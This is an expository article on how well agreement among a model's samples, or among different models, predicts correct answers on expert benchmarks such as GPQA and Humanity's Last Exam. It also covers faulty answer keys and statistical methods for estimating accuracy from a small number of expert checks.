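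Agreement between different models can be a worse guide to which answers are right than agreement between samples from one model, even though different models' answers are more independent. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, panels of different models were 12 to 17 percentage points more accurate than equally large sets of samples from one model, but their agreement was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower.

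Removing the multiple-choice options also makes it more likely that both models are wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested a large pool of models on the same 79 GPQA Diamond questions with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% when the options were removed. With options, at least one model got each question right, but without them, every model missed the same ten questions. Lucky guesses explain part of this difference, because when many models guess among four options, at least one will usually be right. Chen counted only whether all the models were wrong, so they may have given many different wrong answers to those ten questions.

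### Why the estimates differ

The studies disagree less once it is clear what each of them counts as a shared error:

| Study | Questions | What counts as shared | Share of one model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Written answers on trivia or school science | Both models make the same stable error | 10% of stable errors |
| Ding | GPQA with four options | Both majority answers are the same wrong option | About 25% to 42% |
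| Gorbett and colleagues | Claims to judge true or false | Both models accept the false claim | About 60% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Finance, mostly multiple-choice | Both models are wrong, with any answer | About 65% |

(Ding's range assumes that GPT-4.1 was wrong on about 24 of the 46 questions, in line with its overall accuracy.)

The share of wrong answers that match between models rises when there are fewer possible answers and when the definition of a match is looser. The models' abilities probably matter too. Tan and colleagues compared a mid-sized model with a much larger one, both from an older generation, while the regression by Kim and colleagues suggests that two strong models would match more often when wrong.

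Shared training data is a plausible cause of the remaining matches, since developers use much of the same public text. None of these studies examined training data, so they can't distinguish a misconception that both models learned from a wrong option that any model would be likely to choose. Errors in the answer keys further inflate the overlap.

### How much a matching answer adds

Ding's published rates allow a rough estimate of how much a match between two models raises the odds of a right answer on GPQA. GPT-4.1 was right on about 22 of the 46 questions. Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer on about 19 of those 22, and on 10 of the 24 that GPT-4.1 got wrong. By Bayes' rule, a match with Sonnet 4.6 roughly doubled the odds that GPT-4.1 was right, raising the probability from 48% to about 66%. Opus 4.7 matched GPT-4.1 on about 16 of the 22 and 6 of the 24, so a match with it nearly tripled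 the odds, raising the probability to about 73%.

High agreement among GPT-4.1's own samples multiplied the odds that its answer was correct by only about 1.2. On these questions, one other model's answer was therefore better evidence than dozens more samples from GPT-4.1. But the estimates rest on very few questions, and the Claude models had the advantage of reasoning before they answered.

Agreement between two models adds almost no evidence that an answer is correct if one model is nearly a copy of the other. Kim and colleagues found that two related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong. Outsiders can't always tell when models share a common origin. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched on more than 99% of their shared errors, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

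A user also cannot double the odds that an answer is correct again for each further model that agrees, because a question that has led two models to the same wrong answer is more likely to mislead a third. In Chen's study of 67 models on MATH-500, a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that all 67 would fail together on about 2% of the problems, but they did so on 5%.

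## Audits of expert benchmarks and their answer keys

Some errors that models share come from the tests. The people who build an expert benchmark choose its questions, and their choices can make wrong answers that a model gives consistently more common than they are in ordinary expert work. They can also put a wrong answer in the key, so that a model that gives the right answer ten times out of ten appears to repeat a mistake.

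### How HLE and GPQA questions were chosen

Contributors to HLE had to try each question on several leading models of the time before submitting it. Phan and colleagues accepted an exact-answer question only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed this screen and went on to human reviewers, and the final benchmark has 2,500 questions.

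GPQA's creators screened questions with people instead of models. Specialists wrote each question and three wrong options meant to look plausible. Other specialists and skilled outsiders then tried to answer it. The Diamond subset contains questions that the specialists generally got right and most outsiders got wrong.

### How selection adds stable errors

Suppose experts collect 1,000 questions from their daily work. A model knows the answer to 600 of them, gives the same wrong answer every time to 80, and guesses on the other 320. Its guesses are right 30% of the time and are never all the same when a question is repeated. The organisers ask the model each question once and keep the ones it gets wrong. This removes the 600 questions it knows and the 96 it guessed correctly, leaving the 224 it guessed wrong and all 80 stable errors.

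Stable errors make up 26% of the questions in the selected set, up from 8% in the original collection. The model hasn't changed, but the share of its unanimous answers that are right falls from 88% (600 out of 680) in the original collection to zero in the selected set.

Screening out every question that at least one of several models answers correctly selects for the mistakes the models share. Suppose four models know the same 600 answers and guess independently on the 320, each with a 70% chance of being wrong. All four guess wrongly on about 24% of those questions (0.7⁴), which leaves 77. If all four also make 40 of the 80 stable errors, and at least one model knows the answer to each of the other 40, the benchmark has 117 questions. Shared stable errors make up 34% of the benchmark, compared with 4% of the original collection.

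The effect is strongest for the models that did the screening. A newer model may answer many of the questions correctly, and Nakkiran and colleagues' results on SimpleQA show that selection doesn't always spoil calibration for other models. But different models often choose the same wrong answer, so newer models probably still make some of the same errors.

GPQA's wrong options may have a similar effect. Question writers often make wrong options plausible by using the results of common mistakes. If a model forgets to convert Celsius to kelvin and its result isn't among the options, it has a reason to check its working. When the result is listed, the model will choose the same wrong letter every time it makes the mistake. Nobody has measured how often this happens on GPQA, but the outsiders' score of 34% on the full set, against 25% for blind guessing, suggests that the wrong options were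 hard to rule out.

Questions that come up in a hospital or laboratory go through neither process, so many are easy for a model and nobody has designed them around likely mistakes. A unanimous answer should therefore be right more often on these questions than on HLE or GPQA, though everyday questions have other problems, such as missing information. Researchers could measure the difference by sampling models repeatedly on questions that HLE's screen rejected and on questions it accepted.

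### Wrong answer keys in HLE

The screen also favoured questions with wrong answer keys. When the key is wrong, a model's correct answer counts as a failure, so the question passes. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and nearly all of these passed, they would account for about 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers, or 16%. The reviewers couldn't be expected to catch them all, because the organisers didn't require them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

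Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in HLE, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The rate is 25% with a single reviewer, so further review seems to settle some objections in the key's favour. Disagreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong, because the reviewer may be mistaken.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for science, found more problems in July 2025 when it checked 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It used independent experts and Crow, an AI agent that searches scientific papers. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the high error rate to the rule that models had to fail each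 question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, a news report on the audit, says 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading.

The organisers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29% measure slightly different things. FutureHouse compared the answers with published papers, but papers can be wrong and its agent can misread them. It also left out questions with images. Even 18% is about six times the share of faulty questions that SimpleQA's creators estimated for their own benchmark (3%).

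Wrong answer keys distort the results most where a model is most reliable. Suppose a model gives unanimous answers to 500 questions, and 400 of them are correct. If 18% of the keys are wrong, 72 of the correct answers count as errors, as do nearly all of the 100 incorrect ones. The measured error rate among unanimous answers is then 34% instead of 20%, and 42% of the apparent stable errors are correct answers.

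### Repairing the benchmark

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified* (February 2026). Outside experts judged each question, its answer key and its worked solution separately. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. The team found 668 questions sound as they were, repaired 1,143 and left 689 marked as uncertain.

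The 1,143 repairs don't correspond to 1,143 wrong keys, because some only corrected the worked solution or the notation. To see how the repairs affected scores, Zhai and colleagues tested models on text-only questions whose wording or key had changed. The table gives results for five of the seven models in their main comparison. Its last column, which is approximate, is worked out from the published scores for these questions and for the full text-only set:

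| Model | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 63 | 28 | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 74 | 45 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 59 | 27 | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 47% | 70 | 28 | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8% | 43% | 83 | 47 | 24% |

GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on the full text-only set, compared with 38 on the repaired questions. This implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions had their wording or answer key changed.

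Zhai and colleagues drew five answers per question but published only the average accuracy, so the results don't show how often all five matched. Still, some of the answers that models repeatedly gave and the original HLE key marked wrong are probably right. Wrong answer keys probably explain a smaller share of the high-agreement errors that Ding found on GPQA, because specialists had answered most of the Diamond questions correctly.

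When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty wording in questions, the models' average stated confidence rose by between 2 and 11 percentage points. Low confidence may therefore help to find ambiguous or contradictory questions. But a model is not given the answer key, so an error in the key doesn't change the model's confidence or consistency on a well-worded question.

### Whether the repairs favour the models

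The models' answers helped produce the repaired benchmark. Repeated failures by strong models could prompt experts to re-examine a question. Models also proposed new answers from a prompt that included earlier model responses, and a separate prompt had a model choose among three proposals. If the models shared a mistake, the experts might have changed a correct key to match it, which would have raised the models' accuracy scores even though their answer was wrong.

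The scores give some grounds for this suspicion. If the new keys followed the models' consensus, even weak models that shared it would score well on the repaired questions. All seven models scored between 43% and 52% on those questions, but between about 24% and 48% on the rest. Grok 4.1 did far better on the repaired questions than on the rest.

But the original screen could produce the same pattern. It removed easy questions unless their keys were wrong. Those questions are easier than the rest of HLE, so weaker models can also get them right once somebody corrects the keys. The published scores can't show which explanation is right.

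Individual repairs can also be hard to judge. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each token. The task was to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original key gave a rate below 1, because the hardware performs the two calculations slightly differently. The repaired key gives exactly 1, the theoretical value. The original answer is defensible, because an engineer who ran this check might well see a rate just below 1. Other repairs are better supported. In one mathematics question, the new key for the dimension of a space, n(n+1)/2, follows from Bott's formula, a standard theorem.

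Zhai and colleagues had two teams of experts propose repairs independently, had people make the final choice, and did not treat agreement between models as proof. The models still got about half of the repaired questions wrong, so the experts can't simply have adopted those models' answers.

A blind check would be more convincing. Specialists could answer a random sample of the repaired questions without seeing either key or any model's answer. If their answers matched the new key much more often than the old one, this would be good evidence that the repairs were right.

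### When models agree against the key

Model answers can be useful in an audit even if they don't decide its outcome. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models 90 questions, 73 of them multiple-choice, from four statistics exams ranging from high school to doctoral level. They flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly, then checked the flagged questions against the original exam materials.

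The audit found two wrong keys, both in a high school examination. One ruled out every type of inference, although inference to a population was correct. The other listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The remaining flagged questions had no confirmed key errors. Some were difficult, and others required the models to interpret an image or use a result from an earlier question they had not been given.

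Flagging therefore told the researchers where to look, but they still had to examine each question. How often a flag reveals a wrong key depends on how many keys are wrong and how often the models share a mistake. Consider two examinations with 1,000 questions each, where a question is flagged if the models agree on an answer that differs from the key:

| | Easy examination | Hard examination |
|---|---|---|
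| Wrong keys | 30 | 180 |
| Wrong keys on which the models agree on the true answer | 24 | 54 |
| Correct keys on which the models agree on a false answer | 10 | 123 |
| Flagged questions with a wrong key | 71% | 31% |

The hard examination has six times as many wrong keys, but a flagged key is less likely to be wrong. The models know fewer of the answers and share more mistakes, so they more often agree on a wrong answer when the key is correct. Adding more models doesn't solve this problem for expert questions if they all make the same mistake.

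Flagging also misses some wrong keys. If a question writer relied on one of the blogs that call aluminium the lightest structural metal, a model that made the same mistake would match the key and be marked correct. An audit that reviews only questions where the models and the key disagree would never find this error. It would mostly correct keys that lower the models' scores and leave those that raise them. To avoid this bias, auditors should also review a random sample of questions where they agree.

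### What HLE's calibration error measures

HLE's official calibration error uses the model's stated confidence, which can be very different from the agreement among its answers. A model might give ten different answers to a question, an agreement of only 0.1, and state 90% confidence each time. The improvements in calibration error after Zhai and colleagues' repairs therefore don't show that agreement became better calibrated.

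They also don't show that the models became better at judging their own answers. For a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, the calibration error is roughly its average confidence minus its accuracy. GPT-5.2's results imply an average confidence of about 77% before the repairs and 80% after them. Its calibration error fell because more of its answers were counted as right.

Selecting questions that models fail also raises the measured calibration error. A model that always states 80% confidence has a calibration error of 30 percentage points on a test where it gets half the questions right, and 80 points on a test made up only of questions it fails. A high calibration error on HLE therefore partly reflects how the organisers chose the questions.

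Phan and colleagues describe high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, meaning plausible but false output. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) object that either can occur without the other. A model that always gives a false answer with a stated confidence of 0% hallucinates every time, yet its calibration error is zero. If its answers were always true and it still stated 0% confidence, it would have the maximum calibration error without ever hallucinating.

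Real models rarely behave like either example. Those tested on HLE have mostly been overconfident, so a high calibration error has usually meant many confident wrong answers. But the objection matters when comparing models, because one model could have a lower calibration error than another by reporting its doubts more accurately while giving just as many false answers.

Kalai and colleagues also criticise how HLE and GPQA score answers. Both give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model always does at least as well by guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

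This scoring would make wrong keys much more costly. If 18% of the keys were wrong, a model that gave the true answer to every question would gain a point on 82% of them and lose nine on the rest:

average score = 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 9 = −0.80

The model would score higher by answering "I don't know" every time, which earns zero. At a threshold of 50%, where a mistake loses one point, the same model would average 0.64. Heavy penalties therefore need a more accurate answer key than HLE's.

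### Scores in late 2026

Scores on HLE have risen quickly. Kalai and colleagues noted in 2025 that every reported score was below 30%. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. Newer models may have scored higher since. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, which leaves little room for improvement.

HLE is therefore more useful than GPQA Diamond for studying the errors of current models. A model that scored 55.5% on all 2,500 questions would have about 1,100 wrong answers. But if experts dispute 15.4% of HLE's keys, as many as 385 of those wrong answers could involve a disputed key. For a model that scored 80%, it could be as many as 385 of 500. As models improve, a larger share of the apparent errors on the original benchmark will come from its answer key.

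Researchers could instead use the 668 questions that Zhai and colleagues judged sound. This would remove most of the wrong answer keys, but it might also make agreement look more reliable than it is. The team looked more closely at questions that strong models kept failing, and classified doubtful ones as repaired or uncertain. The 668 may therefore include fewer of the questions on which models share a mistake. Reporting results separately for the sound, repaired and uncertain questions would show how much the choice of questions affects the results.

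## Estimating accuracy on an expert benchmark from agreement

Repairing an answer key takes a lot of expert time, so researchers would like to estimate a model's accuracy without one. In theory, they can use the model's mean agreement over a benchmark, which equals the accuracy of its majority answers if agreement is calibrated.

On GPQA this estimate is badly wrong. GPT-4.1 had a mean agreement of 0.89 in Ding's audit, which predicts that 89% of its majority answers are right. Only 48% were. Agreement overestimated accuracy for every set-up in the audit, by between 16 and 41 percentage points:

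| Set-up | GPQA: mean agreement | GPQA: majority accuracy | AIME: mean agreement | AIME: majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 39% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, compared with nano | 83% | 51% | 51% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, compared with GPT-4.1 | 82% | 52% | 46% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 46% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, compared with chain-of-thought | 80% | 52% | 58% | 36% |
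| GPT-4.1 mini with chain-of-thought | 79% | 58% | 61% | 44% |

Subtracting a fixed amount from agreement doesn't give a reliable estimate of accuracy, because the gap between the two differs across models and benchmarks. Mini's agreement was 30 points higher than its accuracy on the GPQA questions it shared with GPT-4.1. Subtracting 30 points from GPT-4.1's agreement gives 59%, which is still 11 points above its accuracy.

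Althoubi had the same problem with a confidence score that combined agreement with five other signals. A version fitted to Gemma 3 models ranked the answers of Olmo 3 models well, but its calibration error on them was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for a version fitted to Olmo 3. A correction therefore has to be fitted to the model and the kind of question it will be used on.

### Comparing models by agreement

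Agreement could still rank models correctly if it overestimated their accuracy by similar amounts. It ranks GPT-4.1 nano and mini correctly, since mini is ahead on both measures. But on GPQA, GPT-4.1 was seven points more consistent than mini and four points less accurate. The accuracy difference could be chance, and the two models were equally accurate in Ding's rerun with fixed model versions. Even so, someone with only the agreement figures would have concluded that GPT-4.1 was clearly more accurate.

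Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, found a complete reversal among three larger models. They asked each model the questions of MMLU-Redux, a four-option test of general knowledge, ten times. They counted a question as consistently answered if at least nine of the ten answers matched:

| Model | Temperature | Questions answered consistently | Accuracy |
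|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.3 | 99% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.3 | 96% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.7 | 91% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.0 | 87% | 82.3% |

At temperature 0.3, the most consistent model was the least accurate and the least consistent was the most accurate. A developer could also easily manipulate the ranking. The lower rows show that reducing the temperature makes Qwen2.5 consistent on nine more questions in every hundred, with almost no effect on accuracy. These models had to give the answer letter immediately, so the figures may not apply to models that reason first.

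### Correcting the estimate with checked answers

Agreement can't replace the answer key, but it might reduce the number of answers that experts have to check. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with a mean agreement of 0.85. Experts check its majority answers to 100 of them, chosen at random. On those 100, agreement averages 0.84 and accuracy is 0.55, so agreement overstates accuracy by 0.29. Subtracting this from the average over all 1,000 questions gives the corrected estimate:

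estimated accuracy = 0.85 − (0.84 − 0.55) = 0.56

In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this kind of correction into a general method. It combines a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions, and its confidence intervals are valid however biased the predictions are. Here agreement serves as the prediction. The main condition is that the checked questions are a random sample. If the experts checked only questions on which the model's samples disagreed, they would miss the wrong answers it gives consistently, and the correction would be too small.

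Rearranging the formula makes it clearer what agreement contributes:

estimated accuracy = 0.55 + w × (0.85 − 0.84)

With w = 1, this is the estimate above, and with w = 0, it uses only the checked answers, not agreement. Agreement therefore adjusts only for whether the checked questions happened to be easier or harder for the model than the rest. In the example they were slightly harder, so the estimate goes up by a point.

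Giving agreement its full weight can make the estimate less precise. Suppose agreement has a standard deviation of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.2 with correctness. The 100 checked answers alone give a 95% confidence interval of about 9.8 points either side of the estimate. The correction with w = 1 widens this to about 10.0 points, because agreement adds more noise than it removes.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by choosing the weight from the data. For estimating accuracy, the best w is the slope of a straight line fitted to correctness against agreement:

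w = correlation × standard deviation of correctness ÷ standard deviation of agreement

In the example, w is about 0.4 and the estimate is 0.554. Sampling the model on another 900 questions narrows the interval by only 0.2 points, to about 9.6 points.

### How many checks agreement can save

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that when the unchecked questions far outnumber the checked ones, the best weight reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction about equal to the square of the correlation. Experts can then check fewer questions, by the same fraction, and get the same precision. They derived this rule for differences in quality between two machine translation systems, but the algebra is the same for the accuracy of one model.

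Ding's results suggest savings like these:

| Set-up | Correlation of agreement with correctness | Variance saved | Checks needed instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on GPQA | 0.20 | 4% | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain-of-thought on GPQA | 0.38 | 14% | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 mini on AIME | 0.59 | 35% | 65 |

These figures are rough because Ding reports rank correlations, while the rule requires ordinary (Pearson) correlations. The saving also shrinks as experts check more of the benchmark, because it must be multiplied by the share of questions left unchecked. If experts check 100 of 1,000 questions, the 35% saving falls to 31%.

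Overconfidence doesn't reduce the saving. If a model's agreement were 40 points too high on every question, the correction would remove the error completely. Gao and colleagues point out that even a score with a negative correlation would help, because the weight would become negative. But stable wrong answers reduce the saving, because they have the same high agreement as many right answers and so weaken the correlation.

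The same method can compare two models. Experts check both models' answers to the same questions, and the correction uses the difference in agreement on each one. This would guard against the misordering of GPT-4.1 and mini, because the checked answers would show that the more consistent model was not more accurate. In Gao and colleagues' translation data, checking both systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than checking them on different inputs.

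### Choosing which answers to check

Researchers can also use a confidence score to decide which answers to check. In October 2026, Choi, Kuai and colleagues tested this in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, using the models' stated confidence instead of agreement. They sorted a model's answers into bands by confidence, checked a random sample from each band, and weighted each band's accuracy by the number of answers in it. As with the previous method, the confidence only has to separate answers with different chances of being right, so it doesn't have to be calibrated.

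They simulated the expert checks with MMLU-Pro's answer key, repeating each audit 5,000 times. GPT-5.5's true accuracy was 80.5%. With 200 checked answers, the typical error of the estimate was 2.46 percentage points when the checks were spread over the bands in proportion to their size, and 4.56 points when every band got the same number. The equal split did worse because most answers were in a few high-confidence bands. If one of five bands holds 90% of the answers, an equal split gives that band only 40 of the 200 checks.

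Checking 200 answers at random, without confidence bands, would give a typical error of about 2.8 points. Proportional checking needed roughly a fifth fewer checks to reach the same error, while the equal split was much less accurate than random checking.

Nobody seems to have run the same test with agreement, but Ding's figures allow a rough estimate of the result. If researchers split GPT-4.1's GPQA answers into those with agreement of at least 0.8 and those below it, proportional checking would save only about 2% of the checks. For mini with chain-of-thought, it would save about 11%.

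Choi and colleagues also tested whether a second model could do most of the checking. Such a judge makes mistakes, so experts have to measure how often it accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. The accuracy estimate is then:

accuracy = (share of all answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) ÷ (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones and 70% overall, the estimated accuracy is (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ (0.90 − 0.40), or 60%. A small denominator magnifies any error in the measured rates.

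Of 56 pairings between a model and a judge on MMLU-Pro, only six would have needed fewer expert checks than a random audit. On a similar test with images, none would have. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many expert checks as a random audit. A judge that accepts nearly every answer can judge most of an accurate model's answers correctly and still be poor at spotting its errors.

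A rule that accepts high-agreement answers is a judge of this kind. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a threshold of 0.8 accepts about 83% of the right answers and 71% of the wrong ones. Under Choi and colleagues' formula, an audit based on this rule would need more than 40 times as many expert checks as a random audit. The weighted correction avoids this because its weight falls towards zero when agreement is a poor predictor of correctness.

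### The guessing limit

On a multiple-choice test, agreement is a weak indicator of accuracy partly because a model that guesses is sometimes right, and nothing in its output separates a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi calculated how much this limits the AUROC of any score based on the model's own output.

The derivation assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. Let a be its accuracy, c the chance of guessing correctly (0.25 with four options) and K the share of questions it knows. Then a = K + (1 − K)c, which gives:

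K = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

The right answers consist of known answers, K, and lucky guesses, (1 − K)c. At best, a score ranks every known answer above every wrong one. It can't do better than chance at ranking lucky guesses against wrong answers, so those pairs count half:

highest possible AUROC = [K + ½(1 − K)c] ÷ a

Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA Diamond. Over 1,000 such questions, it would know the answer to 181 and guess on 819. About 205 of the guesses would be right, so more than half of its 386 right answers would be lucky guesses. The highest possible AUROC is (181 + 102.5) ÷ 386, or 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, a little under half of the way from chance (0.5) to that limit, though it looks nearly useless on a scale that ends at 1.

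The limit rises with accuracy and with the number of options:

| Accuracy | Limit with four options | Limit with ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.386 | 0.735 | 0.912 |
| 0.60 | 0.889 | 0.963 |
| 0.90 | 0.981 | 0.994 |

A blind guess is almost never right on exact-answer questions, so the limit on AUROC is close to 1. A low AUROC there needs another explanation.

In Althoubi's study, agreement stayed below the limit for all eight model set-ups on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. But the limit depends on the assumption about guessing, which may not hold for expert benchmarks. Althoubi argues that partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out one option, would make the true limit lower. Tempting wrong options would raise it. If they meant that Gemma's guesses were right only 15% of the time, fewer of its right answers would be luck and the limit would be about 0.86. The limit of 0.735 is therefore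 better read as an estimate than as a strict maximum.

Each of the 16 results was at least 0.094 from its limit, so lucky guesses can't be the only reason agreement misestimates accuracy. Stable wrong answers are an obvious possible reason for the rest of the error.

### Why studies disagree about the strength of agreement

Althoubi reports AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.96 for agreement in the main comparison of Qwen3 models, while Ding calls agreement a weak predictor, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59. Most of this difference disappears when the results are made comparable.

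The two numbers are on different scales. If a share p of the answers is right and few answers have exactly the same agreement, then roughly:

rank correlation = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

When half of the answers are right, an AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.52. Both figures describe the same ranking, though a reader might call the first strong and the second moderate. Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed Ding's data and got AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.85, which overlap with Althoubi's.

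Althoubi's highest figures, from 0.92 to 0.96, come from MATH-500, where the models write out exact answers and lucky guesses are rare. The figures from 0.81 to 0.89 come from pooling four other benchmarks, two in mathematics and two multiple-choice. Pooling can make agreement look more informative than it is within each benchmark. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right, all with an agreement of 0.9, and 30 of 100 hard questions right, all with an agreement of 0.5. Within each set, agreement can't rank the answers, so the AUROC is 0.5. Over all 200 questions it is 0.81, because agreement separates the easy set from the hard one, which is little help to someone whose questions all come from the hard set.

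Althoubi's and Ding's results largely agree on graduate-level multiple-choice questions. On GPQA Diamond alone, Althoubi's AUROCs run from 0.605 to 0.800. Ding's GPQA correlations convert to AUROCs of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, with the highest value for mini with chain-of-thought. The models in Althoubi's study all wrote out some working, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

### What a report should contain

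Studies could prevent many of these misunderstandings by reporting the same basic figures. They should report mean agreement and accuracy separately, because readers can't work out one from the other. They should also report the error rate among high-agreement answers and the share of all errors that have high agreement, both of which Zhang and colleagues recommend in their finance study.

Zhang and colleagues also propose reporting the share of consistent errors in which every answer was identical, and using a small labelled sample to estimate how many errors pass a consistency filter before applying the filter in a new field. A small sample may contain too few errors for this estimate. At their overall error rate of 8.7%, 100 checked answers would contain about nine errors, too few to show whether 40% or 80% of errors are consistent. On questions as hard as GPQA was for GPT-4.1, 100 answers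 would contain about 50 errors.

The number of samples and the temperature matter because both affect which wrong answers look stable. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) examines how to divide a fixed number of model calls between questions and repeats. It favours increasing both at the same rate, so four times as many calls would cover twice as many questions with twice as many repeats of each. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, and once all of them are in use, extra calls can only add repeats, which don't make the accuracy estimate much more precise.

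Althoubi adds that studies should state how many responses contained a usable answer and how many were cut off by a length limit. One model in Althoubi's study seemed to give 20 different answers on a four-option benchmark until Althoubi excluded responses that matched none of the options. Counting such responses as answers makes a model look less consistent than it is.

On multiple-choice tests, a report should also say whether the options were shuffled between samples, because a preference for one letter can raise agreement. And it should describe the quality of the answer key. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, such a report would look like this:

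| Item | GPT-4.1 in Ding's audit |
|---|---|
| Mean agreement | 0.89 |
| Majority accuracy | 48% |
| Error rate at agreement of 0.8 or more | 48% |
| Share of errors with agreement of 0.8 or more | About 71% |
| Samples and temperature | 50 samples at temperature 1 |
| Prompt | Written by each participant, without chain-of-thought |
| Option order | Shuffled in a separate test on 48 questions |
| Answer key | Original GPQA Diamond key |
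| Model version | Not recorded; fixed in a later rerun |

### Consistency as a goal in itself

One could object that consistency shouldn't be judged only as a sign of accuracy, because people may want a system to behave the same way each time regardless. Pinhanez and colleagues give the example of a customer service chatbot that answers identical questions differently, which in many countries could expose the company to legal claims. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists consistency as a part of reliability in its own right, alongside robustness, predictability and safety.

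The most detailed case for this view concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had 15 models attempt each task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, a test of general assistance, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is:

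outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does one that fails every time. An agent that succeeds in three attempts out of five scores 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to measure consistency separately from ability.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how useful they are. Suppose both succeed 60% of the time. If one always fails on the same 40% of tasks, its developers can identify those tasks and either fix the failures or hand the tasks to people, but they can't plan around the failures if the other agent fails on different tasks each time. The researchers accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, though current agents are far from that, and that consistency isn't always desirable, for instance in a brainstorming tool.

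Their results give some reason to measure it. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

This is a good argument for measuring consistency, but consistency is still not a substitute for accuracy. Predictable failure is useful only if developers know which tasks the model fails, and they can find that out only by checking results. It doesn't help a user who asks an expert question once and gets a wrong answer that the model would repeat.

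Outcome consistency also differs from agreement. It compares successes and failures, so researchers can calculate it only if they can mark each attempt right or wrong. An agent that gives five different wrong answers has an outcome consistency of 1 but an agreement of 0.2.

Outcome consistency can also hide faulty marking, because it treats constant success and constant failure alike. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and Rabanser and colleagues compared results with and without those tasks. Removing them raised accuracy and clearly improved calibration, but consistency did not improve reliably. The formula suggests one reason. If an agent solves a task correctly every time but the answer key is wrong, its recorded success rate falls from 100% to zero while its consistency score stays at 1.

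Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations could require a minimum level of consistency before deploying an agent. For expert questions, organisations would also need to require a minimum level of accuracy. Otherwise, a developer could meet the consistency requirement by lowering the temperature, and a model that repeats its mistakes would pass more easily than one whose mistakes vary.
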